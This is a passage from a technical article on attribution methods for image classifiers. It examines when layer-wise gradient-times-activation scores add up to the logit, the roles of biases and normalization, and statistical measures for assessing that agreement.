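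Some networks multiply a channel by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that they compute from the same activations. Mehri and colleagues prove that if the input scores and bias attributions for each of two signals add up to that signal, those for their product add up to twice the product. A sigmoid gate doesn't meet this condition, so the total isn't exactly double, and the error varies with the image.

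**Softmax.** Attention layers, the main component of transformers, take an average of their inputs, weighted by a softmax over matching scores. The weights also depend on the inputs, so the derivative again has extra terms. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the inputs and matching scores are centred on zero, the excess depends on the covariance between them. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the matching scores are functions of the inputs.

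**Local response normalization.** A few older networks, including AlexNet and the original InceptionV1, divide each activation by a number that grows with the activity of neighbouring channels:

y = h / (c + aS)^p

Here S is the sum of the squared activations in those channels, and a, c and p are constants. Scaling up the whole layer changes y at a rate of

y · (1 − 2p · aS/(c + aS))

When the activations are small, the bracket is close to 1 and the layer changes the total little. As they grow, the bracket approaches 1 − 2p. Grabska-Barwińska lists p as 0.75 for AlexNet, which gives a limit of −0.5, and as 0.5 for InceptionV1, which gives a limit of zero. So in strongly active parts of an image, the contribution to the total could vanish or change sign. This affects only totals taken before such a layer, and the identity still holds for every layer after it.

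Layer normalization is the most drastic case. It subtracts the mean of an image's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalization after training, it calculates both from the current image. Doubling all the activations also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the output stays the same. The function therefore has degree 0, and its scores must add up to zero.

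In practice a small constant ε keeps the result slightly above or below zero. Ali and colleagues derive the exact relation, leaving out the learned scale and shift that usually follow:

T_before = ε/(Var + ε) · T_after

where Var is the variance of the activations. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, the total before the normalization is about 1/100,000 of the total after it.

In a network that ends with layer normalization followed by a linear layer, as many vision transformers do, the total after the normalization differs from the logit only by a constant. Just before the normalization, the total is close to zero whether the logit is 2 or 20, so the difference is nearly the whole logit.

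The individual scores needn't be small, since the positive and negative ones cancel. The gradient formula in *Observable Propagation* (2023) includes a projection that removes any part pointing in the direction of the centred activations, which leaves the gradient at right angles to the activations. The cancellation would be especially misleading in a search for images with balanced excitation and inhibition, because the two totals would be almost equal on every image.

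Moving to an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem. If everything between that layer and the normalization is piecewise linear, the layer's total plus the bias attributions in between must still be about zero, so the total is roughly the negative of the sum of those bias attributions.

The identity can fail badly in trained transformers. Mehri and colleagues compared summed pixel scores with the model output for seven vision transformers on 100 ImageNet images and found an average error of 8.3. Adding the bias attributions, which would eliminate the error in a piecewise-linear network, raised it to 11.0. In a transformer trained on handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that the summed input scores were almost anticorrelated with the output, so higher totals tended to go with lower outputs.

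### Is the cause nonlinearity or biases?

Hamblin and colleagues say that scores fail to add up from pixels to class probabilities because the final softmax flattens the gradient and because the relationship between pixels and later layers is nonlinear. They therefore expected a better match between layers inside the network. They do not mention biases in this explanation.

The first reason doesn't apply to logits. In a piecewise-linear network, the second reason and the identity describe the same thing, although they seem to conflict because the gap in the identity consists entirely of bias attributions.

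The gap between the total and the logit comes from the network's biases. In a linear network, this gap is the same for every image. It varies only if the network also has ReLUs or max pooling, which change how much of each bias reaches the logit. Without biases, nonlinearity creates no gap, so the scores for min(x_1, x_2), whose network has none, add up exactly. "Nonlinearity between the pixels and later layers" and "a bias sum that changes with the image" both describe the combined effect of biases and nonlinearity.

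The identity implies that even a very deep and nonlinear network has no gap if it has no biases, which would not be expected from nonlinearity alone. It also explains why early layers are more prone to a gap, since more biases and switches lie between them and the logit. But the gap needn't grow steadily towards the pixels, because bias attributions can be positive or negative, and one layer's may cancel another's.

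The gap between the total and the logit depends on training as well as architecture. Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with increasingly strong penalties on large gradients and measured the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its closest competing class. As the penalty increased, the median size of the pixel total for this difference rose from about 40% of the median difference to almost 100%. The medians can be close even if the total and the difference don't match on individual images.

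### Why one score per unit cannot capture everything

A natural response to the identity is to look for a better score, one that shares out the biases among the units so that nothing is left over. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this always has a cost. Their result concerns saliency maps, which assign one number to each input, and it applies equally to the units of a hidden layer. They consider two properties:

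- **Completeness** means that the output can be worked out from the scores and the input together. This is a looser requirement than having the scores add up to the output, because any formula will do. A second version asks only for the change in output from a baseline, using the scores at both points.
- **Weak dependence** means that within one linear region, the scores depend only on the region's weights and constant, and not on where in the region the input lies. The plain gradient has this property.

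No saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for all piecewise-linear functions. With D inputs, the function in one region is w·x + b, which has D weights and one constant. Weak dependence means that the D scores must be calculated from those D + 1 numbers alone. D scores are too few to distinguish every set of D + 1 numbers, so two different functions must share the same scores. Completeness would then require one formula to give the outputs of both functions throughout the region. But two affine functions that agree throughout a region are the same function, which contradicts the assumption that they are different.

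The functions 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2. At x = 3, their outputs are 7 and 11, so the gradient and the input alone do not determine the output.

The counting step relies on the scores changing continuously with the weights and the constant, an assumption missing from the proof. Without it, a single score could store two numbers by alternating their decimal digits. No practical method does anything like that, so the omission doesn't matter much.

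Some models are exceptions. In a piecewise-linear network without biases, the gradient satisfies both weak dependence and completeness, because the products of gradient and input sum to the output. In a linear model with a bias, the gradient satisfies weak dependence and the baseline version of completeness, because subtracting the baseline output cancels the bias.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The second input seems more important than the first at (1.5, 1.5) and less important at (4, 4), although the function has the same weights at both points. The scores correctly describe how the output builds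 up along the path from zero, so this is a fault only if they are meant to describe how the function behaves at the end of the path.

Gradient-times-activation has neither property in a network with biases. Its scores change within a region because the activations do, and they contain no information about the constant. For example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both give a score of 6 at x = 3. The full gradient avoids the impossibility result by keeping a separate number for every bias. Srinivas and Fleuret also combine these numbers into a heat map called FullGrad, but they acknowledge that the impossibility result still applies to this map.

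## How to measure agreement between totals and logits

If a layer total is always 5 below the logit, the agreement is perfect by one measure and poor by another. The choice of images and classes can change the result just as much. Sarpong and Commey treat completeness both as a property that a method can have by design and as a quantity to measure. Methods that guarantee completeness pass such a measurement trivially, but it is informative for gradient-times-activation at most layers, where completeness is not guaranteed.

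### Five measures on four inputs

The small network with two inputs and three hidden units is enough to compare the measures by hand:

| Input | Logit | Hidden total | Hidden gap | Pixel total | Pixel gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 7 | −4.5 |
| (1, 3) | 11.5 | 11 | 0.5 | 14 | −2.5 |
| (3, 1) | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | −4.5 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | −2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the totals and logits follow a straight line:

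r = cov(f, T) / (sd(f) · sd(T))

Here sd is the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. If the points lie exactly on a rising line, r is 1. The hidden layer has an r of 1 because its gap is always 0.5. The pixels have an r of about 0.97. Adding a constant to the totals or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change r. If we divide every pixel total by 10 and add 100, r is still about 0.97, although the totals are now far from the logits.

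The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values. It measures only how consistently a higher logit comes with a higher total, so it ignores any distortion that keeps the order. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value out of numerical data* (Schwen and Rueschenbaum, 2018) gives an example in which one quantity rises steadily with another but along a curve, and the Spearman correlation is 0.96 while the Pearson correlation is only 0.64.

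The Spearman correlation for the small network's pixels is exactly 1, but this depends on which four inputs are in the sample. Adding the input (0, 1.5), which has a higher logit than (2, 1) but a lower pixel total, would lower the correlation below 1.

The mean absolute gap is the average of |f − T|. It is 0.5 for the hidden layer and 3.25 for the pixels. Unlike the correlations, it detects a constant gap, but it can't distinguish a constant gap from a varying one. A gap of 3.25 on every image would give the same average. It also depends on the logit's scale. If you double the weights and bias of the last layer, every logit and total doubles, and so does the mean absolute gap, while the ranking of the classes and both correlations stay the same.

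The absolute gap between total and logit is hard to compare across networks. Mehri and colleagues call this gap the "completeness error", and for summed pixel scores in seven vision transformers they found averages from 1.3 to 13.6. The totals in the network with 1.3 don't necessarily follow its logits ten times better than those in the network with 13.6, because its logits may vary less.

Regression fits the line T = a + b·f that comes closest to the totals. The slope b is how much the total rises, on average, when the logit rises by 1, and the intercept a is the predicted total when the logit is 0. Perfect agreement would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, but totals that scatter widely around the line can give the same values.

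A regression that predicts the total from the logit is more useful here than the reverse, because its slope differs from 1 only if the gap tends to rise or fall with the logit. Predicting the logit from the total can give a slope below 1 even when the gap is unrelated to the logit. For example, if such a gap varies as much as the logit, the slope is 0.5.

A relative gap divides the gap by the size of the logits, which removes the units. Dividing the mean absolute gap by the standard deviation of the logits is more reliable than computing |G|/|f| for each image, because |G|/|f| becomes misleadingly large when the logit is close to zero. On an image with a logit of 0.01, the hidden layer's harmless gap of 0.5 would be 50 times the logit. Tense images, where excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, have logits close to zero, so |G|/|f| is least reliable on the images that matter most for studying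 inhibition.

| Measure | Hidden layer | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.97 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Slope and intercept | 1 and −0.5 | 1.03 and 3.15 |
| Mean absolute gap divided by sd(f) | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The concordance correlation combines some of these in a single number, which is 1 only if every total equals its logit. Schwen and Rueschenbaum recommend it for checking whether two measurements are identical. It is 0.99 for the hidden layer and about 0.8 for the pixels. But a low value doesn't show whether the cause is an offset, a change of scale or scatter, which have very different consequences.

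### Is correlation the wrong tool?

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) object to using correlation to compare two instruments. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large meter and a small one. The correlation was 0.94, but the small meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use.

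They recommend looking at the differences instead. The mean difference shows the bias, which you can subtract. The mean plus or minus two standard deviations gives the "limits of agreement", which should contain about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normally distributed. For the pixel gaps in the small network, the mean is −3.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the limits are −6.25 and −0.25. (Four inputs are far too few for a real estimate.)

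Hamblin and colleagues nevertheless chose Pearson as their main measure. They argue that the logits are roughly normally distributed and that the overall scale of the scores doesn't matter for finding tense images. This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection. Bland and Altman wanted to know whether one instrument could replace another, but nobody needs to replace the logit with the layer total, because the network already outputs the logit. Multiplying every score by the same positive factor also doesn't change how the images rank.

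A constant gap is more of a problem. Hamblin and colleagues pick their tense images from those where the feature's activation is just below zero. If the scores summed to 15 less than the activation on every image, the inhibitory total on the tense images would exceed the excitatory total by about 15, yet the Pearson correlation would still be 1. The absolute distances they report in an appendix would show such an offset.

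### How the gap's spread sets the correlation

Pearson responds to how much the gap varies, and the relation is simple if the gap is uncorrelated with the logit. Since T = f − G, the covariance of f and T is then just sd(f)², and the variance of T is sd(f)² + sd(G)². Substituting both into the definition of r gives

r = sd(f) / √(sd(f)² + sd(G)²)

The mean of the gap has dropped out, and only its spread relative to the logit's remains. If the logits have a standard deviation of 4, the formula gives these correlations:

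| sd(G) | r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the gap varies three times as much as the logit, yet r is still clearly positive. So the correlation can be weakly positive even when the totals consist mostly of the gap.

Turning the formula round shows what a published correlation implies about the gap:

sd(G) = sd(f) · √(1/r² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the gap is 14% of the logit's standard deviation. It is 33% at a correlation of 0.95 and 48% at 0.9. So if the logits have a standard deviation of 4, the error on a typical image is about 1.3 even at a correlation of 0.95 and after you subtract the average gap.

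The assumption roughly holds for the small network's pixels, where the correlation between the gap and the logit is only −0.09. The logits have a standard deviation of 5.62 and the pixel gaps 1.5, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.966 between totals and logits. The actual correlation is 0.968.

When the gap and the logit have a correlation ρ that isn't zero, the formula becomes

r = (sd(f) − ρ·sd(G)) / √(sd(f)² + sd(G)² − 2ρ·sd(f)·sd(G))

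When both standard deviations are 4, r is 0.87 if ρ is −0.5 and 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. If the gap is always half the logit, ρ and r are both 1, because the total is an exact rescaling of the logit. The regression slope equals 1 − ρ·sd(G)/sd(f), so it is 0.5 in this case, whereas it would be 1 if the total always equaled the logit.

The formula also explains why r depends on the range of logits in the sample. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 in two sets of images, r is 0.89 in the set whose logits have a standard deviation of 4, but 0.45 in the set where it is 1. Bland and Altman found a smaller effect in their breathing data, where r was 0.94 for everyone together, but 0.88 below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 above. A sample of tense images has a narrow range of logits by design, so it could produce a low correlation even if the scores add up as well as they do for other images.

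*Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* reports a case of low correlation with small errors. The device's blood oxygen readings barely correlated with the reference values, which were nearly constant, but at rest the readings were off by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

Comparisons between layers of one network avoid this difficulty. For a given class and set of images, the logits are the same whichever layer you score, and so is sd(f). A lower correlation at one layer must therefore come from that layer's gap. This doesn't hold for comparisons between networks, because sd(f) can differ too.

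### Which logits and which images

To test whether the total changes with the logit from image to image, one can correlate the two across many images, separately for each class. Hamblin and colleagues did this for 20 randomly chosen logits, using all the images in ImageNet's validation set, and averaged the 20 correlations.

You could instead take one image and compare the totals and logits of all 1,000 classes. This tests whether the totals rank the classes correctly on that image, which is a different question. The result also depends on how much the output biases differ between classes.

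A term that all the logits share, which training leaves unconstrained, also affects the two designs differently. On a single image, it shifts the gaps of all the classes by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a correlation across classes. The shift can vary between images, and it then affects the correlation across images for every class.

Pooling all pairs of images and classes into one calculation mixes the two questions, and the answer can be wrong in either direction. Take two classes and three images:

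| Case | Class A logits | Class A totals | Class B logits | Class B totals | r within each class | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 1 | 0.16 |

In the first case, the totals move in the opposite direction to the logits within each class, but the large difference between the classes hides this when they are pooled. In the second, the totals follow the logits exactly within each class, but a constant gap of −10 in class B distorts the pooled figure. Statisticians call the first reversal Simpson's paradox. Schwen and Rueschenbaum illustrate it with a medical treatment that succeeds more often than another in each of two groups, but less often when the groups are combined.

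The choice of class also matters. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a randomly chosen class is the labelled class of only one image in a thousand. A correlation for that class mostly measures how well the total follows the logit on images of other things. That is useful for studying inhibition, but a large gap between the total and the logit on only the 50 images that show the class might hardly affect r.

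Scoring the predicted class, as Mehri and colleagues do, covers the case that most users want to explain. But it mixes classes with different output biases, and it tends to narrow the range of logits because the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. To study recognition of one class, it would be better to keep the class fixed and calculate the gap separately for images that do and don't show it.

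Averaging over classes can hide differences between them. If ten classes have a correlation of 1 and ten have 0.4, the average is 0.7, the same as if all twenty had 0.7. But the scores are safe to use for half the classes in the first case and doubtful for all of them in the second. Averaging over images can hide differences too. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for data other than images, plots the absolute gap for each sample. In one test, the largest gap was about 1,700 times the smallest.

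Significance tests on the correlation don't help measure agreement, because with 50,000 images even a correlation of 0.01 is significant at the 5% level. Bland and Altman remark about medical instruments that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated.

If a method scores something other than a layer's own units, you also have to choose which output to compare the total with. Kůr and colleagues study scores for concepts, which are patterns of activation that together reproduce a layer only approximately. They call the mismatch between the summed scores and the output computed from the reproduced layer "additivity error", and the mismatch with the original output "attribution error". A method could have no additivity error and still give a total that differs from the original logit, because the concepts leave out part of the layer. When you score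 the units themselves, nothing is left out, so the two errors are the same.

### A control for general activity

A layer total could correlate with the logit simply because some images activate the layer more strongly than others. If strong activation usually comes with high logits, almost any sum over the layer will correlate with them. The simplest control is to sum the activations without multiplying them by the gradients.

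In the small network, the plain sum of the hidden activations is 4, 5, 6 and 1.25 for the four inputs, and its correlation with the logit is 0.67. The plain sum of the two pixels has a higher correlation, 0.79, although it doesn't use the network at all. The pixel total's correlation of 0.97 is therefore less impressive when compared with these sums than when compared with zero.

Another control correlates the total for one class with the logit of an unrelated class. If that correlation is about as high as the one with the class's own logit, the total probably reflects something that affects all classes, such as the image's contrast. Related classes make a poor control, since a photograph of a wolf should raise the logits of several breeds of dog.

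### What to report together

Agreement for each layer and class can be reported with four numbers: the mean gap, the standard deviation of the gap, the standard deviation of the logit, and the slope of the total on the logit. This recommendation is based on the arithmetic above, not on a published standard. For the pixels of the small network, the numbers are −3.25, 1.5, 5.62 and 1.03. The first two separate an offset from scatter, the third gives a scale for judging them, and the slope shows whether the gap depends on the logit. The Pearson correlation follows from the last three numbers, but is worth including so that readers can compare it with earlier work.

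The report should also include the range over classes, the result for the plain sum of activations, and a plot of the gap against the logit for at least a few classes. A plot can show patterns that summary statistics hide, as in Anscombe's quartet, which Schwen and Rueschenbaum reproduce. Its four data series have nearly identical means, variances and Pearson correlations but look very different when plotted. One is a straight line with a single outlier, and another is a smooth curve.

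We can plot the gap, meaning the logit minus the total, against the logit. The logit is the network's exact output and has no measurement error, so a trend in that plot is real. Plotting the gap against the total would be misleading, because a larger gap lowers the total. Bland and Altman advise plotting the difference between two instruments against the average of their readings, but their advice is for instruments that both have errors, where plotting against either reading creates a spurious trend.

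The acceptable gap depends on the use. For ranking images, the gap's standard deviation should be small compared with the differences between the images. For a claim that excitation and inhibition balance, the gap on each image should be small compared with the two totals, E and I, that supposedly cancel.

### Agreement within parts of a map

All these measures use only the total, so they can't detect scores assigned to the wrong units. At the input (2, 1), the hidden units of the small network have scores of 6, −4 and 0. Replacing each score with 2/3 leaves the total at 2. Sharing the total equally among the units on every image would leave every correlation and gap unchanged, although the scores would no longer contain any information about individual units.

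In *Soft Local Completeness*, Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) note that anyone can rescale a poor map, even a completely flat one, until it adds up correctly. They therefore ask for approximate agreement within many parts of the map as well as overall.

They work with pixels and class probabilities. The network's response R to an image is the probability of the chosen class minus its probability for a black image. A mask m keeps some patches of the image and blacks out the rest. The "completeness gap" for that mask is

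R(masked image) − sum of the scores of the visible pixels

With nothing masked, this is the ordinary gap relative to a black baseline. In the paper's example, the response to a photograph of an owl is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when three different regions around the owl are blacked out in turn. A central stripe containing the owl remains visible in all four versions. If the scores add up for every version and none is negative, each pixel outside the stripe must have a score of zero, and the scores within the stripe must total 0.8.

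The flat scores in the small network fail the same test. If you keep only the first hidden unit and set the other two to zero, the logit is 6 higher than it would be with all three at zero. The unit's original score of 6 matches this increase, but its flat score of 2/3 is 5.33 too low.

Real networks respond to combinations of regions, so no map can usually satisfy all the masks at once. Weiss Haddad and colleagues therefore look for the best compromise. They generate random masks, record the network's response to each, and adjust the scores over 500 steps to reduce

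(1 / 2M) · Σ (completeness gap)² / (number of visible pixels)

where M is the number of masks. Two further terms favour smooth maps and maps with few large scores. The division by the number of visible pixels spreads each correction evenly over them, so that with a single mask and a step size of 1, one step would close the gap exactly. The method needs no gradients from the network, only its outputs for the masked images.

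They compared their maps with those of established methods. They recorded the network's prediction while inserting the highest-scoring pixels first in one test and deleting them first in another. The combined score is the difference between the two results. For the convolutional network DenseNet-201 on 10,000 ImageNet images, their method scored 51.4, compared with 46.7 for the best competing method and 32.9 for integrated gradients.

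Part of this advantage is built in, because the test hides parts of the image and measures the output, which is also how the method fits its scores. FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, is a more independent test because it compares scores with the effect of removing whole body parts, and the networks are trained on images that include birds with missing parts. The method led by less there, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for the next best method on ResNet-50 and 0.88 against 0.87 on a vision transformer.

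## What the layer-by-layer tests found

In convolutional networks without batch normalization, layer totals follow the logit closely from the last layer back almost to the first, but pixel totals do not. The agreement is much worse in networks with batch normalization. Hamblin and colleagues found both patterns in 2024 by comparing totals with logits over many images. In 2020, Grabska-Barwińska published the totals for one photograph at every layer of two networks and surveyed how 26 classifiers perform without their biases. The earlier work helps explain the later results, but the two seem to disagree on one point.

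### Twenty logits and 50,000 images

Hamblin and colleagues computed the total at each ReLU layer and at the pixels for their 20 random logits and 50,000 validation images, then averaged the 20 Pearson correlations for each layer. This takes a million backward passes per network, one for each image-logit pair.

The plot shows the average correlation against depth, with depth rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that networks with different numbers of layers can share an axis. The correlation is near its maximum in most layers, but it is lower in the very early layers and drops sharply at the pixels.

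Part of this result was guaranteed, because at the input to the last linear layer the total differs from the logit only by the class's output bias, so the correlation has to be 1. A layer or two earlier, the total still leaves out only a few biases. The correlation could have dropped in the middle of the network, where the total leaves out the biases of many later layers and the ReLUs change how much of each bias reaches the logit. Since it stayed high there, the missing bias attributions must add up to something that varies little between images or varies in step with the logit.

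The rescaled axis makes it hard to tell how many layers count as "very early". The first tenth of the axis covers about one of VGG11's ten ReLU layers, but it would cover five in a network with 50.

The Spearman correlations followed the same pattern as the Pearson correlations, including the drop at the pixels. If the pixel total had risen steadily with the logit but along a curve, or if a few extreme images had spoiled an otherwise good linear fit, the Pearson correlation would have dropped while the Spearman correlation stayed high. Because both dropped, ranking the images by pixel total must give a different order from ranking them by logit.

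Twenty logits are enough to estimate an average. If the correlation at some layer had a standard deviation of 0.1 between classes, the average of 20 would typically be within about 0.02 of the average for all 1,000. But the average gives little information about the worst classes, so anyone studying a particular logit should check that logit.

### The effect of batch normalization

Networks with batch normalization did much worse. Comparing them with older networks can't show whether batch normalization is the cause, because the two groups also differ in depth, layout and training. VGG11 allows a better comparison because it comes in versions with and without batch normalization, and Hamblin and colleagues report results for both.

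The lower correlations mean that in networks with batch normalization, the gap varies more from image to image relative to the spread of the logits. One would expect this if the normalization layers' large implicit biases pass through ReLUs that switch on and off.

In the standard VGG11 design with batch normalization, each of the eight convolutional layers is followed by batch normalization, but the fully connected layers don't use it. The gap at the last three ReLU layers therefore contains no bias from batch normalization, so most of the difference between the two versions should appear in earlier layers.

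Measuring at every ReLU also works better in VGG11, because each layer feeds only the next one and every ReLU layer therefore carries the whole signal. In a residual network, most ReLUs sit inside blocks, so a total there misses the part of the signal that takes the shortcut. A low correlation in a residual network could come from this missing part, which makes the VGG11 comparison the better evidence. However, that comparison covers only one pair of networks, and separately trained networks can differ by chance.

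### Does the total approximate the logit?

Hamblin and colleagues state that the total of a layer's scores approximates the class logit, but their correlations support only the weaker claim that the total rises and falls with the logit. If every total were two thirds of its logit, the correlation would be 1 at every layer, even though a logit of 24 would have a total of 16.

They defend using Pearson correlation on the grounds that scale doesn't matter for selecting images. This is right if the error is proportional to the logit, because tense images have logits near zero, which makes the error very small. With totals at two thirds of the logit, for example, an image with a logit of −0.3 would have a total of −0.2, so its excitation and inhibition would still nearly balance. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed error, which would upset that balance.

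The absolute distance between total and logit, which they plot separately, is a more direct test of the claim that the two are nearly equal, but it doesn't show whether the error is proportional or fixed. Looking at actual totals is the simplest way to see how far a total can be from its logit.

### One gazelle in two networks

Grabska-Barwińska fed a photograph of a gazelle to VGG-16, which has no batch normalization, and to ResNet-50, which does. VGG-16 gave the gazelle class a logit of 23.7. A follow-up paper by Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2021), *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, prints the total at every layer:

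| Layer of VGG-16 | Layer total | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| Convolutional layers 1 to 7 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Convolutional layers 8 to 11 | 15.9 | 7.8 |
| Convolutional layer 12 | 16.0 | 7.7 |
| Convolutional layer 13 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| First fully connected layer | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| Second fully connected layer | 23.9 | −0.2 |

The total hardly changes over the first twelve convolutional layers, whose bias attributions add up to only 0.3. Nearly all of the gap comes from the last convolutional layer, which adds 4.03, and the second fully connected layer, which adds 3.19.

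This fits the high correlations that Hamblin and colleagues found through most of their networks. If the biases of most convolutional layers contribute almost nothing, the total is nearly the same at all of those layers, so its correlation with the logit can't change much between them.

The gazelle also shows that a total can be far from its logit in a network of this kind. At the pixels and the first twelve layers, the total is about a third too low. All the biases together supply 8.0 of the 23.7, so Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues' conclusion that the biases contribute very little to VGG-16's class scores is true of the first twelve layers but not of the whole network. The largest contribution, from the last convolutional layer, is strongest around the edges of the image instead of on the gazelle, and the 2020 paper calls it "clearly artefactual".

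ResNet-50 gave the same photograph a logit of 18.3. Grabska-Barwińska reports totals for the pixels and 17 hidden layers, grouped here by the height and width of the layer:

| Size | Layer totals, from earlier to later |
|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (pixels) | 1.1 |
| 112 × 112 | −2.3 |
| 56 × 56 | −2.2, −1.9 |
| 28 × 28 | −4.2, 3.2, 4.0, −0.6 |
| 14 × 14 | 2.6, −9.5, −4.0, −3.3, −2.8, −0.9 |
| 7 × 7 | 4.0, −2.2, 15.4, 18.3 |

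Only the last two totals are close to the logit, and 11 of the 18 are negative. The difference between neighbouring totals is the sum of the bias attributions that enter between them. Between the totals of −2.2 and 15.4, the biases add 17.6, almost as much as the whole logit. Between 2.6 and −9.5, they subtract 12.1.

Some of these contributions are positive and others are negative, so the gap doesn't grow steadily towards the pixels on this image. It is 27.8 at the layer whose total is −9.5, but 17.2 at the pixels.

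The wild totals were probably not caused by a coding mistake or a missed shortcut connection. After Grabska-Barwińska retrained ResNet-50 to work without biases, the totals at all 18 places were 20.2, exactly the new network's logit. They would not have agreed if the chosen layers had missed part of the signal.

### What a negative total means

The total of −9.5 could be due to biases rather than to net inhibition of "gazelle" that later layers reversed. Grabska-Barwińska proposes the same explanation for why large regions of the ResNet-50 maps change sign from layer to layer.

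A ReLU with a bias can encode a signal in inverted form. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = ReLU(10 − x) and the output is 10 − h, which equals x for any x below 10. At x = 3, the unit's activation is 7 and the derivative of the output with respect to h is −1, so the unit's score is −7. The output bias adds 10, giving an output of 3. A second network with h = ReLU(x + 10) and an output of h − 10 also returns 3 for this input, but its unit's score is 13.

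The two networks compute the same function, and neither inhibits anything. Their totals differ because one codes the signal as a fall in activation and the other as a rise. A network without biases can't code a positive signal as a fall, since ReLU(−x) is zero whenever x is positive. Grabska-Barwińska offers this explanation as a hypothesis about ResNet-50, and most sign changes disappear in the network without biases, which supports it.

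In both of these small networks, the gap between the total and the output is the same for every x below 10, so the two are perfectly correlated. Negative totals for one gazelle photograph are therefore compatible with a correlation of 1 across images. The results for that photograph show that bias attributions in a network with batch normalization can be as large as the logit, but only the 2024 correlations show that they also vary enough between images to change how the images rank.

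### Classifiers without their biases

If biases cause the gap, networks with small gaps might work well without them. Grabska-Barwińska set every bias to zero in 26 ImageNet classifiers from Lucid, a software package for visualizing networks, and measured their accuracy again without retraining. Each classifier had between 3,737 and 124,649 biases.

Removing the biases barely changed the accuracy of the six networks that don't use batch normalization: AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1. Five of the six lost less than one percentage point. (The exception is CaffeNet according to the main text, but one of the InceptionV1 networks according to a caption in the supplement.) The other 20, which include ResNets, MobileNets and later Inception networks, all use batch normalization. Removing the biases destroyed the accuracy of most modern networks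 in this group.

The number of biases doesn't explain the difference. One of the robust InceptionV1 networks has 8,280 biases, and a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalization has 8,281, but the batch-normalized version isn't among the networks that kept their accuracy. This comparison comes close to changing only the normalization, though the two networks were also trained differently.

The likely mechanism is that batch normalization centres each channel before the ReLU. In a channel with a stored mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, normalization turns a value of 2 into −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. If zeroing the biases also removes the stored mean, the same value becomes 1 and passes through. A channel whose values are nearly always positive would then have almost all its units active for every image, so its ReLU would filter out almost nothing. Later layers would receive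 signals very different from those they were trained on.

Networks that keep their accuracy still use their biases for something. Grabska-Barwińska compared the 1,000 logits for an image before and after removing the biases, and repeated this for 200 fits. In the six robust networks, the new logits are very close to the old ones multiplied by a factor α, which is always less than 1:

f_without biases ≈ α · f

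The offset in the straight-line fit was negligible. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, but it lowers the classifier's confidence. With α = 0.5, for example, logits of 5 and 3 become 2.5 and 1.5, and the first class's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73.

This resembles the gazelle in VGG-16, where the pixel total is about two thirds of the logit, and the resemblance may not be a coincidence. In a network without biases, the pixel total equals the logit. Removing the biases from VGG-16 also leaves its maps of gradient-times-activation scores almost unchanged, with a typical spatial correlation above 0.95 at every layer over 2,000 combinations of class and image. If the totals change as little as the maps, then the original network's total is also roughly α times its logit. This would explain how totals can follow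 the logit closely and still be much too small, and anyone could check it by plotting the totals against the logits.

### Why pixel totals fail in networks that tolerate losing their biases

A network that works without biases need not have good pixel totals, even though the gap consists of bias attributions. Accuracy depends on how the classes rank within each image, while Hamblin and colleagues compared different images for the same class. The factor α comes from a separate fit for each image, so it can vary. Suppose a class has a logit of 10 on one image, where α is 0.5, and 8 on another, where α is 0.8. Without biases, the logits are 5 and 6.4, so the order of the two images reverses, although the class ranking within each image is unchanged.

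Removing the biases also changes which ReLUs are on, whereas the layer total keeps them as they are. The small network with two inputs and three hidden units shows the difference at the input (1.1, 2):

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Logit | 7.5 |
| Pixel total | 12 |
| Logit after setting all biases to zero | 10.2 |

The second ReLU is on in the original network but off without its bias, so the altered network's logit doesn't equal the original network's pixel total. A network could therefore work well without its biases and still have large bias attributions on many images.

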